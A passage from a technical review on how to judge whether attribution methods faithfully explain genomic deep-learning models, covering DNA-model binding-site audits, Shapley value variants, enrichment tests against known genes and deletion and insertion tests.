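|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 103,518 | 42,736 (41%) |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | 119,822 | 31,557 (26%) |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 29,350 | 10,404 (35%) |
| SP1 | Binds regions rich in G and C | 15,752 | 1,808 (11%) |
| TBP | Binds regions rich in A and T | 44,042 | 2,313 (5%) |

They adapted three large genomic models to the task: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). They reserved all of chromosome 9 for testing. NTv3 classified between 85% and 95% of the test sequences correctly, depending on the transcription factor, while DNABERT-2 classified only 59% correctly for MAX.

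They then applied five explanation methods to every model: integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, DeepLIFT, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. LIME randomly alters a sequence many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position affects the letters the model predicts at other positions. Because it describes how positions depend on each other rather than how each one affects the binding prediction, it could disagree with the other four methods even if all five were accurate.

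### How far the five methods agreed

Zhou and colleagues ranked the positions in each sequence by absolute score and compared the rankings between methods. The rank correlation between two methods, averaged over models and factors, ranged from −0.021 for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian to 0.373 for in silico mutagenesis and LIME.

These low correlations exaggerate the disagreement between methods. A motif covers a small part of the sequence, and the order of the remaining positions may be mostly noise. If two methods ranked the same 20 positions of a 512-base sequence at the top, in the same order, and ordered the other 492 at random, their rank correlation would be only about 0.11.

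The second measure was the Jaccard similarity of the top 20 positions, which is the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The highest average was 0.494, between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions have a Jaccard similarity of 13/27, or 0.48, so these two methods typically shared about two-thirds of their top positions, not fewer than half, as Zhou and colleagues say. Two random lists would have a similarity of about 0.02.

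### Deletion, insertion and overlap

To measure faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues replaced the bases with N, the symbol for an unknown base, starting with the highest-scoring (deletion). If the scores are faithful, the predicted probability of binding should fall quickly. They also started from a sequence of only Ns and restored the highest-scoring bases first (insertion), which should raise the probability quickly. They summarised each test by the area under the curve of predicted probability, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

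To measure agreement with biology, they found the motif-length window with the highest total score in each sequence and calculated the fraction of the annotated site it covered, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

The table gives the main results, which are for NTv3.

| Factor | Deletion | Median overlap with the site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Fastest fall with in silico mutagenesis, then LIME and integrated gradients; slowest with DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian | Above 0.5 for all five methods |
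| MAX | No separate ranking of methods | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | No separate ranking of methods | 0.2 to 0.4, but near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 and TBP | Area close to 1 for every method | Near zero for every method |

For CTCF, most of the difference between methods appeared within the first 20 to 50 masked bases. Across the factors, integrated gradients usually had the smallest deletion area and the largest insertion area, though both varied widely from sequence to sequence. Insertion worked much worse on SP1 than on the other factors.

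Zhou and colleagues also show two LIME examples, one where the scores peak exactly on the annotated site and one where they peak elsewhere. For most factors, the second outcome was far more common.

### Whether the most faithful method matches biology best

It is unclear from the paper whether the method that does best on deletion also does best on overlap. Integrated gradients did best on deletion for most factors, and in silico mutagenesis gave the steepest curve for CTCF. Zhou and colleagues plot the overlap scores for each method but don't name the best one for any factor or print the medians, so only a few comparisons are possible.

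The binding-site and deletion tests disagree most clearly on CTCF. DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian both had a median overlap above 0.5 with the known binding sites, so a researcher who checked only those sites would have accepted both methods. But masking the bases they ranked highest lowered the prediction more slowly than masking the top-ranked bases from the other three methods. Integrated gradients did better than DeepLIFT on the deletion test, although the two shared more of their top positions than any other pair of methods.

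All five methods failed both tests on SP1 and TBP, so the results for these factors are little help in comparing the methods. The failures more likely have a common cause, which may be in the models.

### What the models learned about SP1 and TBP

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, re-examined the same five factors. They began with the overlap that a random window would achieve. For a motif of length L in a sequence of length N, the average is

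$$\pi = \frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

With N = 512, this estimate of the chance level is 0.039 for CTCF (19-base annotated sites) and 0.020 for MAX (10-base sites). The true chance level is higher because UniBind selects sites close to the strongest signal, which is at the centre of the sequence. A method that simply favoured the centre would overlap CTCF sites by about 0.07. To correct a raw score s for chance, they calculated (s − π)/(1 − π), where π is the chance level. The corrected score is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match.

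They then trained their own models, using unbound regions with matching proportions of G and C, and explained them with integrated gradients. The table shows the corrected overlap, averaged over three to five training runs, alongside three other measurements. The deletion effect is how many standard deviations further the prediction fell when they masked high-scoring bases first than when they masked bases at random. The last column is the model's area under the ROC curve minus that of the best classifier that only counts short words in the sequence.

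| Factor | Corrected overlap | Deletion effect | Prediction when fully masked | Lead over counting short words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.57 | −0.13 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GATA1 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| MAX | 0.29 | 2.32 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| SP1 | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| TBP | −0.01 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Correcting for chance matters more for SP1 and TBP than for GATA1. It shows that the small remaining overlap for SP1 and TBP is no better than chance. Han and Kim stress that the correction overturns the original classification, in which GATA1 was a partial failure, but GATA1 already ranks second on their uncorrected scores, and Zhou and colleagues had reported similar overlaps for GATA1 and MAX.

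The table also shows a clearer difference between faithfulness and agreement with biology than the original audit did. On SP1 and TBP, the explanations missed the binding sites completely, but the bases they ranked highest still affected the prediction much more than random bases did. The explanations found binding sites best on CTCF, but masking the high-scoring bases there affected the prediction no more than masking random ones.

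Counting short words works almost as well as the full model on SP1 and TBP, so a model can do well on them without finding one particular site. Han and Kim also gave the models completely random sequences. The average prediction for these was 0.98 for TBP and 0.95 for SP1, higher than the 0.75 and 0.92 for real bound regions, so the models can predict binding without a real binding site. The same test gave 0.86 for MAX, whose sites the explanations often found, so a model can respond to composition and still use the motif when it is present.

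The contrast between the two factors also disappeared. Zhou and colleagues had chosen TBP because it binds regions rich in A and T, but G and C make up 58% of the letters in both factors' bound regions. TBP's motif is rich in A and T, while the promoters around it are often rich in G and C.

The design of the audit is another reason to expect low overlap. Only 5% of the TBP sequences and 11% of the SP1 sequences have an annotated site. If about half of the sequences are bound regions, roughly nine in ten of TBP's bound regions have no annotated site, compared with fewer than one in five of CTCF's. A model trained on the TBP data therefore has to identify most bound regions from other features, and it may use the same features in the regions that do have a site.

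Zhou and colleagues conclude from the SP1 and TBP results that none of the methods reliably identifies what drives the predictions. But perfectly faithful explanations would give the same results if the model relied on composition. The model's evidence would then be spread over hundreds of bases, so no short window would stand out, and masking the top 50 would barely change the prediction.

### Problems with masking and with the annotated sites

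Replacing bases with N in a deletion test gives the model an input unlike the sequences it learned from, which explains the odd result for CTCF. In Han and Kim's CTCF model, the prediction for a completely masked sequence was 0.60, which counts as binding. As they masked more bases, the average prediction fell from 0.68 to 0.56, rose to 0.77 with a quarter of the sequence masked, and then declined. If the prediction rises when evidence is removed, it can't measure how important that evidence was. NTv3's predictions for CTCF did fall in the original audit, so the problem depends on the model.

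Masking causes another problem for DNABERT-2, which processes DNA in chunks of several bases. Replacing single bases with N breaks up the chunks. A 512-base sequence has about 112 chunks before masking and 186 after masking 50 bases, so the prediction may change because the chunks are different. Han and Kim report that Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) avoided this in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2* by masking whole chunks and keeping the number of masked bases equal between models.

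The overlap score has a different limitation, because the model may not use the annotated site. Zhou and colleagues describe UniBind's sites as experimentally validated, but they were chosen partly for their resemblance to the known motif. A bound region may also contain weaker copies of the motif that are missing from UniBind, or the motif of a partner protein that helps the factor bind. If the model uses either of these, a faithful explanation would score poorly.

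Retraining also changes the result. Three training runs on GATA1 gave corrected overlaps of 0.48 to 0.49, but two more gave 0.32 and 0.27 with almost the same accuracy. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between SP1 and CTCF, but it makes the smaller differences between CTCF, GATA1 and MAX less certain.

### Better recovery with specialised models

Groups that design models for regulatory DNA report much better results. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how accessible each stretch of DNA is, which depends partly on the transcription factors bound there. The networks read 2,114 bases and predict both the total signal in the central 1,000 bases and its distribution from base to base.

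In their first models, explanations of the total signal gave patterns that matched well-known transcription factors, including CTCF, SP1 and GATA1 with its partner TAL1. Explanations of the base-by-base distribution gave many patterns that matched no factor. These patterns resembled the sequences that Tn5, the enzyme used in the experiment to cut accessible DNA, tends to cut.

To remove this effect, Pampari and colleagues trained a separate network on regions where few factors bind, so that it learned the enzyme's preferences, and had the main network learn only what was left. Inserting the enzyme's preferred patterns into random sequences changed the uncorrected predictions but not the corrected ones. The explanations of the uncorrected model had correctly shown that it was using the enzyme's preferences, although they matched no known biology. A researcher who chose an attribution method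 by how well it matched the motif database would have favoured one that didn't reveal the model's use of these preferences.

After the correction, the models yielded 41 to 60 distinct motifs in each of five cell lines. CTCF and SP1 motifs appeared in all five, while other motifs appeared only where biologists would expect them, such as the motif for the liver factor HNF4A in liver cells. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* applied the same approach to 203 cell types, after checking that the separate network had learned the enzyme's patterns and no transcription factor motifs.

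Pampari and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect how strongly each site contributes to binding. In liver cells, their scores for CTCF motifs correlated above 0.89 with scores from separate networks trained on CTCF binding data. The region's accessibility correlated at −0.1 with the binding networks' scores, and an established method for detecting bound sites at 0.2. This is good evidence that two models trained on different experiments learned similar things about CTCF. However, both sets of scores come from attributions, and a site that fits the motif closely would probably score highly in both. Comparing them with a simple measure of how well each site fits the motif would show how much the networks add.

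These results are compatible with the near-zero overlap for SP1 in the audit. The audit used different models and tasks, and it tested whether the annotated site was the highest-scoring stretch in each individual sequence. TF-MoDISco pools tens of thousands of regions, so a motif that stands out in only 5% of 30,000 regions still provides 1,500 examples, more than enough to form a clear pattern. A model can therefore use SP1's motif often enough for TF-MoDISco to find it, even if the highest-scoring stretch in most individual sequences is somewhere else.

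## What a match with known biology does and does not show

Researchers who take a match as proof that an attribution is faithful rely on an argument like this one, though few papers write it out:

1. The reference set is right, so its genes do matter in the disease.
2. The model predicts the disease accurately, so it uses those genes.
3. The attribution method ranks those genes highly.
4. Therefore the attribution reports what the model uses.

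Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if an unfaithful attribution would probably have ranked those genes lower. Otherwise, an unfaithful attribution could produce the same match.

The argument also depends on the model being sound, although researchers often use the same match as evidence that it is. Hanczar and colleagues used their DisGeNET overlap to support both relevance propagation and trust in the network. The first use depends on the network using cancer genes, and the second depends on the explanation being accurate. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports the stronger objection that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests only the model's accuracy. But this check can test the model only if the explanation is faithful. If both are in doubt, a match is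 evidence about the model and the explanation together.

### Four ways to get a match without a faithful explanation

| Rival account | How the match arises | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| The scores follow expression or variance | Markers tend to be active, variable genes, which the method favours whatever the model does | The premises may all hold, but an unfaithful method would have ranked the markers highly too |
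| The model uses a correlated stand-in | The method gives a marker credit for another gene's effect | The model is accurate without using the marker |
| The architecture favours the markers | The markers are hubs, or the network has their pathways built in | The markers would score highly even if the model had learned nothing about the disease |
| Researchers selected the match afterwards | They tried several rankings or reference sets and reported the best | The markers rank highly only in the version they reported |

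*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an extreme example of an explanation that matches prior knowledge without depending on the model. An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without using the image classifier, but its output can look like a good explanation of that classifier. For expression data, ranking genes by variance could similarly match known biology without using the model.

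Stand-ins are common because genes in the same pathway are often correlated. A stand-in can also represent a process that affects thousands of genes, such as proliferation in the breast cancer study by Venet and colleagues.

An attribution may be faithful even when the network's architecture is biased. A network wired around hub genes can respond strongly to them even before training, and an accurate explanation would reflect that response. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned the genes' importance from patients. In P-NET, for example, the score of the cancer gene TP53 became negative after Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted its score in networks trained on shuffled labels.

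Researchers can select results after the fact without being dishonest. Zhou and colleagues note that people who inspect explanations tend to notice the cases that fit their expectations and dismiss the others as noise.

### A marker that the model never uses

A small example shows how an attribution can match known biology better by describing the model's function less accurately. A model takes the expression of two genes, A and B, and outputs the value of B:

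$$f(x_A, x_B) = x_B$$

Gene A is a known marker and gene B isn't on any list. Across patients, their values follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and each gene's values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one patient, both values are 1.

Shapley values depend on v(S), the output when only the genes in S are known. There are two common ways to handle an unknown gene. The conditional version, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues call observational, predicts the unknown gene from the known ones, so if gene A is 1, the expected value of gene B is 0.9. The interventional version draws the unknown gene from its overall distribution, regardless of the other genes' values, so the expected value of B stays at 0.

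| Known genes | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each gene's score is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second. In the conditional version,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.45, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0)+(1-0.9)\big] = 0.55$$

In the interventional version, A scores 0 and B scores 1. That describes the function correctly, because changing A never changes the output.

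Suppose the model also uses a third gene, C, with a weight of 0.2. C is uncorrelated with the other two genes, isn't a known marker, and also has a value of 1 in this patient. It scores 0.2 under both methods. The conditional method ranks the genes B, A, C, so its top two include the marker. The interventional method ranks them B, C, A, so its top two don't include the marker, even though they are the two genes the model uses. Averaging absolute scores over all patients gives the same two rankings. A researcher who chose the method with more known markers among its top genes would therefore choose the conditional one, which ranks A, a gene the model doesn't use, above C, which it does use.

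Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a clearer example with two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1. The function uses only one of them, but conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional version a mistake. They distinguish between a feature in the world and the number entered into the algorithm. The real expression of gene A may be closely tied to that of gene B, but an analyst can change the input for A without changing the input for B. To find out what the algorithm does with an input, the analyst should therefore break its link with the other inputs, as the interventional version does. The original SHAP paper defined its scores with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an easier approximation.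 Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct definition, and they wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. They object that the interventional version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in real data, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. In the two-gene example, it may combine an A value of 1 with a B value of −2, which is more than six standard deviations from the value expected given A. This is harmless if the model just outputs B, but a neural network was not trained on such patients, so its output for them could be almost anything.

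The conditional version is also hard to use in practice because it requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that any errors in that estimate carry over to the scores. Such errors are hard to avoid with thousands of genes and a few hundred patients. ExplainerPFN estimates attributions from the data and the model's predictions, without access to the model. It cannot test what the model would do with a different input, so it is necessarily true to the data.

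*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that which version is right depends on the purpose. It compares the two versions in three experiments, all with simple models.

In the first, they trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero. Its conditional score was nonzero because it correlates with the features in the model. The researchers suggest that conditional scores could help reveal when a model indirectly depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as one the developers deliberately excluded.

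The second experiment concerned loan applicants who want to reduce their predicted risk of default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by score and, in that order, set them one at a time to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on the prediction.

The third used real gene expression data from leukaemia patients. The researchers chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that gives many genes a weight of zero. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one did, and both beat a random ranking. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can miss the gene that affects the response. The conditional ranking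 spreads credit over the group, which brings that gene back into the ranking.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that a biologist looking for the causes of a drug response should prefer the conditional version for a sparse model like this one. This is reasonable because the biologist cares about the disease, not which gene the lasso happened to pick. But the experiment also shows a serious weakness in using overlap to judge faithfulness. The reference set was complete and correct, which no real one is, yet the scores that credit genes the model doesn't use still overlapped with it more.

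The researchers also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. The interventional scores then recovered more of the 40 genes than they had with the lasso, and about as many as the conditional scores had. Computing them took seconds, while the conditional scores had taken six hours. The explanation method was the same, so the better match came from the change of model.

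### The reference set can decide the winner

*Causal Integrated Gradients* presents a method that is explicitly true to the data. It uses a map of which genes regulate which to pass some of each gene's credit back to its regulators, even regulators the model doesn't use. The paper says the method isn't meant for debugging a model.

In the interferon-β experiment, the method ranked the regulators that respond to interferon higher than DeepSHAP and standard integrated gradients did. When the reference set was differentially expressed genes instead, those two methods did better. This makes sense because regulators' own expression often changes little. Both reference sets contain real biology, but a match with either one doesn't show which ranking best describes the network.

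*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains such conflicts by distinguishing several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. Gene A in the two-gene example is irrelevant in some of these senses but not in others. Suppose disease severity equals gene B's expression plus random noise.

| Kind of relevance | Question | Answer for gene A |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the model's output change when A's input changes? | No |
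| Marginal | Is A associated with severity? | Yes |
| Conditional | Does A add information about severity when B is known? | No |
| Predictive | Would the best possible predictions be worse without A? | No |
| Causal | Would changing A in a patient change severity? | Yes if A regulates B, no if B regulates A |

Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same kind of relevance. Researchers who run enrichment tests usually don't follow this advice, because marker lists mostly record marginal associations, with some causal findings, while faithfulness concerns which features the model's predictions depend on.

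Hanczar and colleagues' toy network is a better argument for relevance propagation than the method's DisGeNET p-values. In that network, relevance propagation gave a low score to an almost inactive input that ranked first by average weight. The comparison doesn't require a list of cancer genes because anyone can work out what the toy network computes.

### How far a match should change someone's mind

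The strength of a match as evidence depends on how likely it is under each explanation. If F means that the attribution is faithful and M means that it matches the reference set, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(F\mid M)}{P(\text{not }F\mid M)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\times\frac{P(M\mid F)}{P(M\mid \text{not }F)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and they treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property for simplicity.

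Suppose that a faithful attribution has a 90% chance of passing an ordinary enrichment test and an unfaithful one has a 70% chance. A pass then multiplies the odds that the attribution is faithful by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Someone who started with even odds should be about 56% confident after the pass that the attribution is faithful.

If the researcher instead compares the markers with random genes of similar expression and variance, the test is harder to pass. The chance of passing falls to 70% for a faithful attribution and 10% for an unfaithful one. A faithful attribution is then seven times as likely to pass, so a pass raises the probability that the attribution is faithful from 50% to 88%.

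| Confidence before the test | After passing the ordinary test | After passing the matched test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 64% |
| 50% | 56% | 88% |
| 80% | 84% | 97% |

The p-value can't replace the 70% or the 10%, because it is the probability of the overlap under a random ranking, and unfaithful attributions are rarely random. In the running example, the hypergeometric p-value was 0.0005. Using it as the chance that an unfaithful attribution would match gives a ratio of 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800, which would justify near certainty that the attribution is faithful.

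A more realistic calculation accounts for the different ways an attribution can be unfaithful. Suppose that a fifth of unfaithful attributions rank the genes almost at random and pass the ordinary test 5% of the time, while the other four-fifths rank highly expressed or variable genes near the top and pass 85% of the time. Then 69% of unfaithful attributions pass overall. A smaller p-value wouldn't necessarily help distinguish faithful attributions from unfaithful ones, because a larger reference set with the same degree of enrichment lowers the p-value both for a faithful ranking and for one that follows variance.

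The matched test helps because biased attributions pass it less often. Suppose seven-eighths of them now pass only 5% of the time, and the rest have some other bias that lets them pass 55% of the time. The overall pass rate for unfaithful attributions is then about 11%.

Matched genes control for expression and variance, retraining on shuffled labels controls for the architecture, and fixing the analysis in advance controls for selection. An attribution can pass one control and fail another, like the relevance scores that beat random genes but not rewired networks. None of these three controls rules out a stand-in. Gene A in the two-gene example is truly associated with the disease, so its high conditional score would disappear with shuffled labels and could easily beat the scores of genes with similar expression. Therefore, 10% is probably too low for a method that spreads credit over correlated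 genes.

### When the known genes are missing

A failed enrichment test has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The attribution is unfaithful | Altering the top-ranked genes changes the prediction no more than altering random ones |
| The model relies on an artefact | Its accuracy falls sharply on samples from another laboratory |
| The model has found new biology | The unfamiliar genes show the same relation to the disease in independent samples, and experiments confirm their role |
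| The reference set is poor or the test is too weak | A list based on other evidence, or a longer top-ranked list, does show enrichment |

The weak match that Jha and colleagues found between their cancer network and COSMIC is compatible with any of these.

Using the same probabilities for the ordinary test, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.3, which lowers the probability that the attribution is faithful from 50% to 25%. Failing is therefore stronger evidence than passing, which raised the probability only to 56%. But this assumes that the model uses known biology, so that a faithful attribution would nearly always match it.

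Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model relies on an artefact, in which case a faithful attribution matches known biology only 30% of the time instead of 90%. Overall, a faithful attribution then matches 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, while an unfaithful one biased towards familiar genes still matches 70% of the time. Passing the test is now slight evidence against faithfulness, because a faithful attribution would expose the artefact, while a biased one would show familiar genes whatever the model had learned.

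Zhou and colleagues recommend a workflow that stops if explanation methods strongly disagree or perform close to random, because they consider the explanations probably unreliable in those cases. This is sensible advice for anyone about to pay for laboratory experiments, but it goes too far as a judgment of faithfulness, because the model may not use the known binding sites. They also warn that a method can satisfy every mathematical axiom and still highlight spurious correlations that the model learned, but a faithful explanation should highlight those correlations if the model uses them.

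In *Beyond XAI*, a proposal for judging claims about cancer genes, Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026) distinguish negative results from inconclusive ones. They count a result as negative only if the test was technically sound and had enough power to find the effect. By that standard, many failed enrichment tests on short lists are inconclusive because they have little power. They add that a negative result doesn't necessarily invalidate the predictive model, because the model may have relied on a correlated or context-specific signal.

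### The case for making the check anyway

An enrichment test takes minutes once a ranking and a suitable list are available, while repeatedly retraining a network can take weeks and a laboratory experiment can take months.

An enrichment test is also good at exposing gross failures. If a programming error shifted the gene names by one row, every score would belong to the wrong gene. The ranking would then be effectively random with respect to the markers and would pass the test only about 5% of the time, compared with 90% for a ranking with the right names. A match is therefore 18 times as likely with the right names as with the shifted ones. But it is hardly any evidence that the ranking is faithful rather than biased towards variable genes, because a biased ranking would probably have matched too.

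Another reason to test explanations against known biology is that the alternatives also have weaknesses. In their guidelines for computational biology, Chen, Yang and colleagues note that no explanation method performs best on every benchmark, and that most of those benchmarks use synthetic data, which may not capture the complexity of real biology. They suggest it may be better to test methods on real data where the mechanism is known. When theory can't show which method is right, a method's success on well-understood cases is some reason to trust it on others.

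This defence is strongest when separate evidence shows that the model uses the known mechanism. If removing a binding motif from a sequence reliably destroys the model's prediction, an attribution that misses the motif has probably failed. The known biology can then test the explanation, because the researcher has confirmed that the model uses it rather than inferring this from the model's accuracy.

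The check is also more informative when researchers report everything they found. Chen, Yang and colleagues praise the developers of BPNet, a model of protein–DNA binding, for scanning the whole genome, reporting all 51 motifs, and explaining why they included each one in the final set or left it out. Readers can then see how much of the model's output matched known biology and how much was unfamiliar.

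### What a match supports under each claim

For claim A, that the attribution reflects what the model uses, an ordinary match mainly shows that the ranking isn't random. A match that remains after the relevant controls is moderate evidence that the scores contain information about the trained model. It doesn't show that any particular gene's score is right, since an enriched list can include many genes that the model doesn't use.

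For claim B, that the model uses established biology, the researcher also needs a reason to think that the credit belongs to the markers rather than to correlated genes. Without one, the safer conclusion is that the model uses information associated with a pathway. Modhukur and colleagues similarly suggest that a score for a group of correlated genes may be easier to defend than a claim about one gene in the group. If the scores are conditional Shapley values, or come from another method true to the data, a high rank alone doesn't show that the model uses a gene.

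A match adds almost nothing to the evidence for claim C, that a gene causes the disease. For a known cancer gene, the causal evidence comes from earlier studies. For an unfamiliar gene on the same list, the match is a reason to investigate further, and the strength of that reason depends on how well claim A is supported.

Modhukur and colleagues applied their own standards to an earlier study that Lingasamy and Patel had co-written. Its title called the gene NR5A1 a "candidate biomarker and druggable target" in ovarian cancer. Its follow-up tested 18 candidate genes in ten tumours without correcting for multiple testing. If the 18 tests were independent, chance alone would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 60% of the time. The follow-up also did not show that the tumours depend on NR5A1. Modhukur and colleagues now say the evidence supports only calling NR5A1 a feature that matters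 to the model, with preliminary laboratory support.

They also point out that researchers can justifiably give a gene a biological label even if nobody has tested the attribution that first suggested the gene. If data from independent patients and well-controlled experiments confirm the gene's role, it no longer matters whether the original explanation was faithful. Faithfulness still matters if researchers use the scores to choose one gene over its correlated neighbours, or claim that the model has captured the biology of the disease.

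### Searching for new genes with a method chosen for finding old ones

Many studies use the known genes on a list as a positive control for the unfamiliar ones. But choosing the attribution method that best matches known biology can make the unfamiliar part of the list worse.

Suppose a model uses 100 genes, of which 50 are known markers and 50 are new. A faithful method ranks those 100 genes at the top, so half of its top 100 are markers. Another method favours well-studied genes, and 80 of its top 100 are markers, including 30 that the model doesn't use. The second method matches known biology better, but its top 100 has only 20 places left for new genes, so it misses at least 30 of the 50 that the model uses.

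Success on known genes is also weak evidence of success on unfamiliar ones if the two groups differ in ways that affect the scores. For example, a method that finds markers because they are highly expressed will tend to miss important genes with low expression, and testing it on those markers would not reveal this.

Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, describe the same danger in benchmarks for predictive models. If a model predicts that a genetic variant affects a gene's function, but the benchmark lacks examples of that kind of variant and labels it harmless, adjusting the model to agree with the benchmark could hide a real discovery. They also warn that repeated testing on one benchmark inflates apparent performance, and that models trained on biased data will probably do best on well-studied genes and worst where new discoveries are most needed.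 Researchers face similar risks if they keep using the same marker lists to choose between attribution methods.

Laboratory follow-up can repeat the mistake if researchers test only the highest-scoring genes, or only those that already make biological sense. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing targets at random across the range of scores, registering the choice before the experiment and reporting every result. Doing this with unfamiliar genes would show directly whether high-scoring genes are more likely than low-scoring ones to matter in the disease.

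## Tests that bear directly on faithfulness

A more direct test of an explanation is to change the features it ranks highly, rerun the model and measure how much the output changes. This test doesn't require a list of markers, and it still works if the model has learned an artefact.

### Removing and restoring the top-ranked features

The deletion and insertion tests described for DNA models work in the same way for gene expression. The researcher replaces the values of the top-ranked genes with neutral ones, such as their averages, or starts with neutral values for every gene and restores the real ones. Two differences summarise the result for the top k genes:

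$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top }k}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{only top }k})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a tumour a cancer probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.60 without the top 100 genes and is 0.90 with only those genes. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35, where higher is better, and sufficiency is 0.05, where lower is better. These scores mean little without a comparison to random genes. If removing 100 random genes lowers the probability to 0.62, the top 100 genes affect the prediction only slightly more than a random set does.

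A third measure, infidelity, tests the size of the scores as well as their order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where I is a random change to the input and φ is the list of scores. The first term is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual drop. In the toy case of two interchangeable genes, integrated gradients score each gene ½ and the plain gradient scores each 0. Removing one gene doesn't change the output, so the gradient is exactly right and integrated gradients have a squared error of ¼. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so integrated gradients are right and the gradient has an error of 1. The gradient wins if more than 80% of the changes remove a single gene, and integrated gradients win otherwise.

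*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines these three measures for two kinds of explanation, those that score every feature and those that select a set of important features, and reports that measures of faithfulness disagree. A single measure can also give different results depending on the replacement values and the order in which features are removed. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, therefore treats such measures as complementary evidence, not a final verdict. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks features by optimising the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Such a ranking will do well on those curves by design, so it needs a different test.

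### Unfamiliar inputs and substitute genes

The output can also fall because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image with the average colour. But a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered images still contained most of the information. The masked DNA sequences that a model classified as bound are another example of this problem.

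One remedy is to regenerate the input instead of filling in the removed part, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) does for video. Another is to fill the gap with a realistic value, but in expression data this can restore the information that the researcher meant to remove. In the earlier example, the model outputs the value of gene B, and genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and both equal 1. Replacing B with its average lowers the output from 1 to 0. Replacing it with the value predicted from A lowers the output only to 0.9, although B is the only gene the model uses. A realistic value can therefore hide what the model depends on. Using the average avoids this problem but may give the model an unfamiliar input. Running the test both ways shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

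Deletion tests can miss genes that substitute for each other. In the toy case, deleting either gene alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that stops after one gene shows no effect. An insertion test does show an effect, because adding either gene to an empty input raises the output from 0 to 1. Researchers should therefore run both tests, and should delete correlated genes as a group as well as one at a time.

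*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) makes the test stricter by comparing models from a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well. If the explanations of two such models rank different features first, each model should respond more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. Suppose one model outputs the value of gene A and another outputs the value of gene B. A faithful method ranks A first for the first model and B first for the second, and changing either gene affects only the model that uses it. A method that only describes the data would probably rank the same gene first for both. The paper calculates this measure for all pairs of models and again for only the pairs whose top features differ, and it reports how often they differ.

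### Retraining without the top-ranked features

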